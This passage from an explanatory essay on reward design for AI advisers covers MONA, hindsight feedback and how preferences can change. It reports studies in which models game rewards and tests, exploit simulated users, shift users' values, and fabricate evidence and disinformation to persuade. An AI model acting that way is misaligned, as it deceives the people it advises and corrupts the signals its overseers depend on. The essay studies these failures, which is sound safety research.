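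Defenders of hindsight can reply that a forecast can be just as flawed as an outcome. An overseer who shares the buyer's mistaken belief about Option A would approve the lie. Hindsight needs a measure that captures what the person cares about, while foresight needs an overseer whom the advice can't easily fool. Both are available in the television shop. The choice between the methods matters more for advice about careers or pensions, where results are hard for overseers to forecast and for developers to measure or simulate.

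### Between a forecast and a real result

Farquhar and colleagues treat the use of outcomes as a matter of degree and list six ways to construct the approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table shows each one applied to the adviser's checklist.

| How the overseer sets the approval | In the television shop |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well the overseer could finish the task from here | Could the supervisor use this checklist to choose a good set? |
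| Predicts how useful the step will be if the AI continues | Should this checklist help the adviser choose a good set? |
| Asks a stronger forecaster | Traders bet on how the sale will score |
| Finishes the task in a simulator | The supervisor uses the checklist to shop in a simulation |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | The adviser makes its recommendation to a simulated buyer |
| Lets the AI finish the task in the real world | A real buyer takes the recommended set home |

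They expect that it will often be right to have the overseer predict how useful a step will be if the AI continues from there. This is less restrictive than asking what the overseer could do alone, because people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't carry out themselves. Using stronger forecasters allows still more plans but brings back some of the risk. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice that a checklist without 8K will lead to a high score, and bid up its price. The supervisor would then approve the hack without knowing why the price was high.

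RLHS most closely resembles having the overseer finish the task in a simulator, since the simulated customer makes the purchase and then judges the advice. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this approach blocks only hacks that an overseer would be very unlikely to complete. If the AI can nudge the overseer into unknowingly completing a hack, training rewards the nudge. They give the loan experiment as an example.

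### Simulated outcomes and real ones

Simulation spares people the results of bad advice during training, and it also limits what the adviser can learn to exploit. If a simulated shop has no returns desk, an adviser trained there can't learn to raise its score by talking unhappy buyers out of returning a television. Farquhar and colleagues say that a system trained in a simulator has no incentive to use features of the real world that the simulator leaves out, but they still think that simulating the whole task gives up most of MONA's benefits.

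But the adviser may learn to exploit the simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on training AI agents for tasks such as customer service, includes an experiment on this in which a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the user. The researchers trained one agent with a user whose replies varied little and another with a user whose replies varied more.

The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards and learned faster than the agent trained with more varied replies. The researchers then tested both agents with a different model, GPT-4.1, playing the user. On retail tasks, the first agent's score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, although it stayed high with the original simulated user. The second agent's score held steady or improved with the new user and eventually overtook the first's.

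The researchers call this user-simulator hacking and suggest that the agent learned phrasings that got extra hints or favourable replies from one particular model. Their evidence is the pattern of scores, which ordinary overfitting could also produce, and they compared two simulated users rather than a simulated user with real people. The rewards in *LOGIGEN* come from checking the final state of a database against the correct one, so the agent could exploit the simulated user but not the check itself.

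RLHS's independence condition covers only the simulation of the outcome. The simulated customer still has to read the adviser's messages, so the adviser can learn that customer's quirks. It might find a phrase that reliably gets Llama-3.1-70B to choose the right television but has no effect on people. Training would reward the phrase, and real buyers would get worse advice than the scores indicated. The adviser could also learn which tone the simulated customer prefers when comparing two shops.

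*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too similar to one another. They gave all their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and adapted without complaint when the agent made a mistake, whereas real people were more likely to object. Training an adviser on such users gives it little incentive to learn to support its recommendations with evidence, because they follow them anyway. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) notes that simulated users may also agree with a model's errors, which lets the model earn approval without completing the task. It proposes training the simulator to behave more like real people.

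Despite these problems, the RLHS adviser did better with real participants than the adviser trained on immediate feedback. But in short conversations about one required feature, a simulated customer has few chances to behave differently from a person.

Rewarding real outcomes would avoid the simulator's errors, but the adviser could then gain by influencing real people and real records. A developer could instead train on simulated outcomes and use real ones only as a check. Farquhar and colleagues used their separate programming tests this way and found that the agent with the higher reward was writing worse programs. The check becomes less reliable if the developer keeps retraining until an adviser passes, because that selects for whatever passes.

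### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks such as sycophancy. If the approval comes from a buyer's immediate rating, a MONA adviser still learns to say that Option A has 8K. In the programming task, some MONA agents wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long programs, rather than MONA, removed the incentive to do this.

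How much MONA prevents therefore depends on what counts as one step. If each message is a step, training can't reward an early message for making a later one more persuasive. But if the whole conversation is a step, an adviser can spend ten messages building trust and then exploit it, because MONA doesn't protect against what happens within a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. Even a single message may be too large if it contains a claim the overseer can't check.

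In the comments on the blog post about the paper, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether training of this kind would produce actions that look good to the judges but don't accomplish anything. Rohin Shah, a co-author, replied that an overseer who wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu link can approve going back at the next step, so the agent would be inefficient but still useful. Shah would also let the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, such as the page a click opens. Advice is often harder to correct, because a buyer may act on a message before anyone evaluates the next one.

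MONA can also reduce performance. An overseer wouldn't have approved AlphaGo's surprising move in advance, so a MONA agent would probably never learn to play it. The size of the loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval exactly equals the future value of each action under ideal play. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the trained system does at least as well as the expert. Both proofs assume perfect optimization and perfectly accurate values, which no real overseer can supply.

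The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems because they consider those systems' reward hacking detectable and fixable. They also don't guarantee that it will work for future systems, because a harmful plan might happen to consist of steps that each look good to the overseer. A system might also pursue a harmful plan that its training never rewarded, because of goals it acquired some other way.

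Heath's other experiments give a first indication of what happens with a less capable overseer. Heath replaced the ideal approval with the difference between the predictions of two simple classifiers, trained on examples of the agent's behaviour. One predicted how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to belong to a hack. In the best of these runs the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer.

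That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath therefore warns that too little training may explain why the agent didn't hack. Blocking the camera and then moving two boxes takes more skill than moving one box, which this agent rarely managed.

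## When advice changes the person who later judges it

The case for hindsight assumes that the buyer wants the same things before and after the advice, and Liang and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of utility. An adviser that can change what the buyer wants has another way to raise its score, even when the buyer knows all the facts.

Suppose the adviser sells Option A, a 4K set and the cheapest television in the shop, to the buyer who needs 8K. Over the next month, the adviser convinces the buyer that only show-offs care about resolution, without hiding that the set is 4K.

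The purchase still scores −1 against the original requirement. But a buyer who no longer needs 8K can use any set in the shop, so the cheapest one scores 1 by the new standard. The honest adviser, who sent the buyer home with nothing, scores 0 by either standard. Training would therefore favour honesty if the buyer judged the advice by the original standard, but it would favour the sale if the buyer judged by the new one. The buyer knows the same facts about the television in both cases.

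Keeping the simulated outcome independent of the adviser's words doesn't help, because the simulator only predicts how the television will perform, and the buyer decides how much that performance matters.

### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll and colleagues, whose 2024 paper includes the example of Alice and her vegetables, developed a framework for cases like this. Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probabilities with which each action changes the state, and one fixed reward function. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds the person's state of mind, θ. This covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person evaluates events. An action can now change the person as well as the world:

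T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability that action aₜ leads to the world being in state sₜ₊₁ and the person being in state of mind θₜ₊₁. Each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which is the score a person in that state of mind would give to action a when it takes the world from s to s′. The same person may score the same event differently at different times, and the model doesn't specify which score should count. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under the reward function of every state of mind the person could reach.

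To say that a system influenced someone, one has to know how that person would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the states of mind they pass through. An objective has an influence incentive if this is true of every best policy π* under that objective:

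P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

Here H is the horizon, the number of steps over which the objective counts rewards.

This definition is broader than that of a control incentive, which exists only if the system could gain by controlling the variable. An influence incentive can also come from a side effect. If the policy that sells the most televisions also makes customers more materialistic, the objective has an influence incentive, even if materialism doesn't increase sales.

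It isn't always clear what inaction would be. A shop without a chatbot may have a salesperson, who also influences buyers, and a system that recommends articles has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default in one of their examples and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state of mind.

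| Who gives the score | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose training adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. Bob gives the first conspiracy theory −100 because he is still in his natural state when he sees it. After that he is a believer, and he gives each further one +100.

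| Number of steps | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over three or more steps, the best policy is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist. If Bob's final self judges every step instead, this policy is best even over a single step. Bob becomes a believer after seeing one conspiracy theory and scores that step at 100, whereas he scores it at 10 if the AI does nothing.

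Carroll and colleagues argue that 800 being more than 100 shows Bob is better off as a believer only if points from his two selves are worth the same. If the original Bob knew that his scores would be added to the believer's, he could protest by scoring the first step at −10,000. The believer could respond with higher scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

The two ways of scoring Bob resemble common training methods. Systems that recommend videos or articles often count clicks as they happen, which is close to moment-by-moment scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to judgement by the final self, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Hindsight feedback also comes from the final self, who now has better information. That information would help if Bob's only problem were false beliefs, but it would not change a buyer who has come to despise people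 who care about resolution.

### Which self should judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and four of them differ mainly in whose judgement they use.

| Who judges | Reason for choosing this self | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The initial self | The system shouldn't gain from changing a person's mind if later opinions don't count | It can hold people to wishes they would have outgrown |
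| The current self at each step | The person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it | It rewards turning people into generous scorers |
| The final self | People often understand events better in retrospect | It ignores every earlier objection |
| The uninfluenced self | People change anyway, and this allows for changes the system didn't cause | It gives no credit for helping people change for the better |

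Having the initial self judge the purchase seems to protect the television buyer. A shop can write down "needs 8K" before the conversation and score the purchase against that, which is how the RLHS experiments measured true utility. This works because a month-old requirement for a television is seldom out of date. It works less well for Charlie, a therapy chatbot user in another of Carroll and colleagues' examples. If the developer learns Charlie's preferences while he approves of his own unhealthy thoughts, the chatbot will go on encouraging those thoughts, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking Charlie again later may not help, because by then the chatbot may have kept him from changing his mind.

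Judging advice by the initial self's preferences doesn't even prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate it and score every step of that life at −10. An assistant that serves his initial self gets him writing and keeps him at it indefinitely. The assistant gains nothing from this change in his preferences, but causes it by helping him do what he initially wanted.

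Scoring by the uninfluenced self leads to the same bad advice, because without the assistant Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry. Under scoring by the final self, the assistant keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops, so that his ambition returns and he approves of the years he hated as a poet. Of the four objectives, only scoring each step by the current self leaves Derek alone, but it is also one of the two that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

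Moment-by-moment scoring can also favor a plan that every version of the person opposes. In another example, the natural self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both prefer to be left alone. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, whereas influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The second total is higher only because the influenced self gives both options higher scores.

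The other four objectives are meant to avoid relying on a judge whom the system has shaped. One adds up moment-by-moment scores but forbids any influence, which leaves inaction as the only acceptable policy in most of the paper's examples. Another covers only the next step, which prevents slow manipulation but not quick flattery. A third relies on a privileged self, such as the person Bob would be if he were fully informed and thinking clearly. Someone has to decide who that self is, and it can't be consulted because no real person ever reaches that state.

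The last objective accepts a policy only if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as inaction. Among those policies, it selects one that can't be improved for some selves without making it worse for others. Taylor is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but both prefer either career to staying stuck, so the rule lets the system encourage Taylor to pursue one. For Bob, the rule permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either causes undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful.

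### What a longer horizon changes

Defenders of hindsight want to wait for the consequences of advice before rewarding it, while many of their critics want training to optimize only for the next step. Carroll and colleagues found the same division among earlier researchers and explain it by describing three effects of a longer horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. A campaign to change the buyer's mind over ten conversations can't happen in a training run that lasts for three. A longer horizon also leaves time for influence to produce gains after an initial loss, as in Bob's case. But it also brings delayed harm into the score, so influence that backfires starts to score badly.

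A numerical example in their appendix shows all three. Leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Changing the person takes two steps and loses 10 points on each. The changed person then gives scores of 9, 8, 7 and so on, which eventually become negative.

| Horizon in steps | Leaving the person alone | Influencing the person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | The change can't be completed |
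| 5 | 5 | 4 | Influence doesn't pay |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence pays |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence pays |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Influence doesn't pay |

Influencing people is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who tried horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find no problem, but a system trained with a horizon of 10 would learn to influence people.

Clickbait is a more familiar case of delayed harm. A misleading headline gets a click today, but the disappointed reader then trusts the site less and gives lower scores afterwards. The best policy is therefore to show clickbait if the horizon is one step, but ordinary news if it is longer. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. This supports the hindsight view, since the reader finds out that the headline was misleading, much as the television buyer finds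 out about the missing 8K.

Critics can point out that this correction depends on the person eventually being disappointed. Bob never is, and Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about cases like his. Suppose a person has two possible states of mind, and changing from the first to the second is permanent. If the changed person's long-run average score per step is higher than the best average possible without the change, then moment-by-moment scoring creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. Bringing about the change loses a fixed number of points, while the total gain grows with every step. If the change loses 100 points and then raises the average by half a point per step, the gain exceeds the loss after about 200 steps, or roughly seven months for an assistant consulted once a day.

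The theorem in the RLHS paper shows that more hindsight brings a rater's choices closer to the right answer when the rater's preferences are fixed. Part of this result reverses if the adviser can change those preferences, because waiting longer may also give the adviser more time to change them.

A developer could get some of the benefit of waiting without this risk by having the buyer rate the advice later, without letting the adviser talk to the buyer for longer. In the RLHS marketplace, the adviser says nothing after the purchase. If a real buyer rated the advice a month later, faults in the television would have a month to appear, and the adviser would have no chance to persuade the buyer during that time. But if the adviser had changed the buyer's mind during the original conversation, that change could still last the month. This approach is also impossible for an assistant that people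 consult every day, because they would keep talking to it before giving their rating.

Critics who prefer short-sighted training also have to check that the system really is short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that always picks the item with the best predicted long-term result, such as the user's total watch time. Developers regularly retrain it on new data. Although the recommender never plans a sequence of recommendations, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as far-sighted reinforcement learning if its predictions are accurate enough. The same would apply to an adviser that picked each message for its predicted effect on next month's satisfaction.

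### Does being glad later make it right?

It may seem odd to call the advice bad if the persuaded buyer is sincerely glad to own the 4K set. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) asks in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* when later gladness is a good reason for a choice. It often is, as when Harman expects to be glad tomorrow that she worked on a paper tonight instead of going to a film, and reasonably concludes that working is the better choice.

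The same reasoning is plainly bad in other cases. In one, a drug would lead people to make terrible choices and feel happy about them. In another, misleading evidence would convince an explorer that an expedition had been worth the expense. Hindsight feedback could correct the explorer by supplying the true facts, but the persuaded buyer is more like the person on the drug, whose judgement has changed along with the results.

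Harman's harder cases involve no mistake. A fourteen-year-old who has a child will love that child and reasonably prefer a world in which the child exists. Harman still thinks the girl should wait to have a child, because her life will go much better if she does. Her love for the child makes her later preference reasonable, but she has no child to love when she decides. A preference can therefore be sincere, informed and reasonable without showing that the earlier choice was right.

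Harman treats people's later gladness about a choice as evidence that it was right, not as what makes it right. The evidence is usually good because what makes people glad is usually also what made the choice good. It fails if the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from an attachment that the choice itself created. It also fails if people are glad only because they can no longer identify with who they would otherwise have been. Harman contrasts this with the view that a good life is one in which a person's desires are satisfied. On that view, the later satisfaction would itself count in favour of the choice, and the persuaded buyer would have less to complain about.

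How glad a person later feels is no better as a guide. Harman imagines Mary, who can barely support her four children. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Mary would later be glad of whichever decision she made, but more intensely glad if she had the child, because people feel love more strongly than satisfaction with a prudent choice. A training process that compared her later ratings of the two decisions would favour having the child, the worse decision.

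By Goodhart's law, gladness becomes a less reliable sign of value when someone is trying to produce it. Nobody is trying to make Harman glad about the paper, so the gladness probably reflects the value of the work. But for an adviser trained on a buyer's later ratings, lowering the buyer's standards may be easier than finding a better television.

Some people lower their standards without an adviser's influence. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the social theorist Jon Elster, discusses adaptive preferences, like those of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A buyer who can't return a 4K TV might likewise decide that 8K is overrated. Later ratings would then overstate the quality of any advice that led to an irreversible decision, even if the adviser never spoke to the buyer again.

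Elster distinguishes sour grapes from learning by asking whether the preference would switch back if the lost option became available. A shop could test this by offering to swap the buyer's TV for an 8K one for free. A buyer who was only consoling themselves would accept, and one who had learned that the difference was invisible might not bother. But a buyer whom the adviser had thoroughly persuaded would also decline, so the offer wouldn't reveal manipulation. Preferring the life one has isn't always sour grapes, either. Harman argues that deaf adults can reasonably be glad that nobody cured their deafness in infancy, because being deaf shaped who they are.

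L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives a reason to doubt that these problems favour judging by the initial self. Paul, a philosopher, argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people things they couldn't have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. So when someone asks an adviser whether to have children, their earlier self can't know what parenthood will be like for them, and their later self will judge it by different values. The choice of judge is much easier for advice about buying a television, which doesn't change the buyer in these ways.

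### Influence that people want

A rule against changing people's preferences would also rule out much good advice. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, but once energised, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100.

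Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's, but many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would not want the system to convert Bob. A rule based only on the scores and how actions change them must treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. The right answer for Diana is also open to dispute, since she may have good reasons for wanting to rest.

Teaching and therapy exist partly to change what people value. A music teacher who had to satisfy a pupil's original taste could never introduce anything the pupil didn't already like. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on Carroll and colleagues' framework, holds that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable". *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports a similar argument by Kanwal and Tran, who want researchers to study how AI systems affect the way people form their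 values over the long term. The paper also warns that an assistant that targets a user's current preferences doesn't account for changes in the user or society.

*Who's in Charge?* considers an interaction harmful to the extent that it makes people's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less faithful to their values. By this standard, neither changing someone's behaviour nor deferring to advice is harmful in itself. But an AI that replaces a user's values with its own can do harm "however well-intentioned" it is.

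Two advisers could leave the buyer with the same television, new preference and high rating, yet by this standard only one would have done wrong. One explained that people can't see the difference between 4K and 8K from the buyer's sofa and suggested checking this in the shop. The other spent weeks making the buyer ashamed of caring about the difference. An outcome reward that records only the final state can't distinguish the two advisers, which supports the critics. Someone who read the messages probably could, which is an argument for supervising the process. A reward based on the original requirement would penalise both advisers equally, even though one taught the buyer something true.

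### Measuring changes in what people value

Several recent studies have tried to measure this kind of influence in real people. Such studies require a stand-in for inaction, which is often static text. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, record people's opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after they talk to a model, and compare the change with the change produced by reading a static flip card.

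*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can shift people's values without being instructed to. The researchers asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas and then fill in a standard questionnaire about their own values. Each participant did this three times, with a different dilemma each time. In the second round, some participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the others read a fixed set of considerations written by the same models. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any values.

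The conversations still shifted people's priorities towards their own interests and away from their obligations to others. Compared with reading the fixed text, the shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot, and came mainly from values about personal success and status. In the third round, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared. Participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far their values moved, so a satisfaction rating would not have revealed the shift.

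The chatbots' influence was a side effect, since nobody had rewarded them for changing anyone's values. The experiment measured this influence relative to reading AI-written text, which may itself have changed participants' values. It therefore doesn't show how their values would have differed with no AI, which is the comparison Carroll and colleagues' definition requires.

Deliberate influence can last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people talked for five minutes to a chatbot instructed to shift their moral judgements. Their judgements were still different two weeks later, while neutral conversations had no effect. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one.

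Changes of this kind are harder to detect in ordinary use. In its main sample of conversations with Claude, *Who's in Charge?* found no clear case of a user adopting a value judgement that wasn't their own. The researchers warn that this is weak evidence, because they could detect one only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. They did find thousands of conversations with a moderate or severe risk of users adopting such judgements. In nearly all of these, users had asked for the moral verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and they rarely disagreed with the answer.

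The right time to ask for a rating therefore depends on how long the influence lasts. After a conversation like those in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, someone asked immediately would be judging with priorities that had just shifted, and even a short delay could let those priorities shift back. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, someone asked a week later would still have been judging by the standards the chatbot had given them.

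## When deception improves the measured outcome

An adviser can gain from deceiving people even when the deception doesn't change what they want. A shop that rewards its adviser for sales also rewards any lie that sells a television. Rewarding the adviser for the buyer's welfare avoids that problem, but it can still favour a lie that benefits the buyer.

### A prosecutor rewarded for being believed

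*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward based on how far a listener's belief moves. It uses a courtroom game built from 1,221 trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. Another plays a juror, who can't see the list. The prosecutor argues for three rounds, and after each one the juror reports a probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's reward is the final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for using the right format, regardless of whether the defendant is actually guilty.

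The fixed list makes lies easier to count. If the prosecutor mentions a witness, object or document that isn't on the list or in the charge description, the prosecutor made it up.

Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, as prosecutors on 1,121 of the trials and tested them on the other 100. The hardest juror to persuade started out 10% sure of guilt and had instructions to demand overwhelming proof. Before training, the two models raised this juror's belief by an average of 49 and 37 percentage points. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, leaving the juror about 96% sure of guilt. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

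In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained model invented a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a public house, although the latest trial in the collection took place in 1913. It also told the juror that the evidence raised the probability of guilt above 90%.

The prosecutor was asked to be honest, and the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so the juror had little reason to doubt the video. The experiment therefore shows what training favours when the listener trusts the speaker's facts. Scepticism about the conclusion didn't reduce the deception. The trained Qwen3-4B used false information in 73% of games when the juror started at 50%, and in nearly all games with the stubborn juror.

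The fabrication carried over to two settings the models hadn't trained on, one where a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house and one where a nutritionist encourages a patient to adopt habits that improve their energy. Both models fabricated substantially more claims than before training, and Qwen3-8B's count more than doubled. Training to win convictions therefore also affected the nutritionist's advice, which is meant to help the patient.

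Honest arguments could also persuade the juror. Wei and colleagues compared 42 persuasion strategies across 8,800 games, adjusting for case strength, model and prompt. False information, misrepresented evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final belief. Logical argument and anchoring (giving the listener an early reference point) were also among them, and the reward gave the model no incentive to choose honest strategies over deceptive ones.

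Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising fabricated claims when the researchers asked whether each claim was true. They made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial. By contrast, the shopping advisers that Liang and colleagues trained on approval mostly kept this ability.

### What reduced the fabrication

Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor a longer prompt that defined 31 permitted strategies and 11 forbidden ones. They also trained some models on demonstration games that contained no forbidden strategies. Both measures reduced misconduct at first, but much of it returned once the models were trained on the juror's belief. Some models acknowledged the prohibitions in their written reasoning but still broke them in their arguments.

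The prosecutors reasoned before each argument and still learned from the reward to fabricate. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) did find that models were more honest the longer they reasoned, when tested on dilemmas in which the disadvantages of honesty steadily increase. Teaching the prosecutors to spot fabrications made them almost perfect at it, but they used about as many forbidden strategies as before.

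Penalizing forbidden strategies worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one that appeared in a game. The best trade-off came from combining this penalty with the longer prompt and clean demonstrations written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini.

| Training | Change in forbidden strategies (4B, 8B) | Change in belief shift (4B, 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt and penalty | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
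| Longer prompt, clean demonstrations and penalty | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

With no penalty and the ordinary prompt, the belief shift grew by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. Honesty therefore reduced persuasiveness somewhat, though the penalised prosecutors still became more persuasive than they had been.

The penalty removed more coercion than distortion of the evidence. One possible reason is that the penalty depends on whether a strategy appears at all, so a prosecutor who has invented one witness can invent a second and a third without increasing it.

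The same language model assigned the penalties and measured the results, so there is also some risk that the models learned to fool this judge. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 games, some from penalised models, which makes large-scale evasion less likely. However, the jurors were all simulated, and the largest prosecutor, which behaved similarly, had only about 14 billion parameters.

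### Competing for customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over audiences with sales pitches for electronics, statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the message that most of them preferred. In some runs, including those in the table, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

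The gain in the table is how far above 50% the trained model scored when the audience compared its messages with the original model's. False content means misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation elsewhere. Another language model with access to the source material judged whether messages contained it.

| Task | Model | Gain in percentage points | Messages with false content, before and after |
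|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen3-8B | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales pitches | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen3-8B | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Campaign statements | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media posts | Qwen3-8B | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media posts | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but false content rose in five of the six rows. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

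El and Zou's headline figures sound more dramatic. They report a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, which is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table. They also report a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but each of these two pairs combines figures from different training runs. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about one extra misleading pitch in every 300.

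The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18.0%, but average disinformation in campaign statements didn't change. The experiment therefore supports a link between winning audiences and deceiving them, but the link is weaker and less regular than in the courtroom game.

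Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They saw only the descriptions, so none of them received the case and found that it wasn't silicone. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrication because they can draw on outside knowledge.

### Whose outcome the reward measures

These experiments don't refute the argument for hindsight, because neither scored advice by how well things turned out for the listener, as Liang and colleagues propose. The juror never learned whether the defendant was guilty, and the shoppers never received the product. A shopper with hindsight could complain that the case wasn't silicone, and training would then discourage saying it was.

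Both rewards are closer to immediate approval in what the listener knows, because they depend on the listener's reaction to a message before anyone has checked it. Training on approval has produced similar behaviour. Liang and colleagues found that when their adviser had no information on whether a product had a feature, it said the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before such training and 84.5% after.

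The experiments count against a looser version of the proposal, in which any real result is a better reward than a rating. Convictions, sales and votes are all real consequences of a message. They are easier to record than the listener's welfare, and businesses and campaigns already track them. A company that says it trains its adviser on outcomes may well mean outcomes of this kind.

Basing the speaker's reward on a better outcome doesn't always remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the courtroom reward were 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. An invented confession that got an innocent defendant convicted would score 0. But if the defendant were guilty and the real evidence were too weak for a conviction, an invented confession that secured one would score 1, while telling the truth would score 0.

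### A lie that helps the listener

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that developers should reward results over approval, but warns that this leaves a "paternalism loophole". People's inflated views of their own abilities and prospects help to keep them going, so a system rewarded for results would learn to overstate. Exaggerating a treatment's benefits gets more patients to stick to it, overpraising a runner gets the marathon training done, and leaving out some facts can persuade the owner of a hopeless business to give it up. A reward based only on the result can't distinguish such deception from honest, competent advice.

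A hypothetical example shows the size of the incentive. A treatment helps 30% of the people who take it, and an adviser can either tell 100 patients the truth or exaggerate the benefit. Each patient the treatment helps counts as 1, and everyone else counts as 0.

| | "It helps about 3 people in 10" | "It helps about 8 people in 10" |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who take it | 50 | 90 |
| Patients it helps | 15 | 27 |
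| Average benefit | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Training on patients' health would favour the exaggeration by 0.12, even though the measurement is accurate and the patients want the same thing before and after the advice. Simulating the outcome wouldn't remove this incentive, just as it didn't remove the incentive to invent the story about the television's breakdowns.

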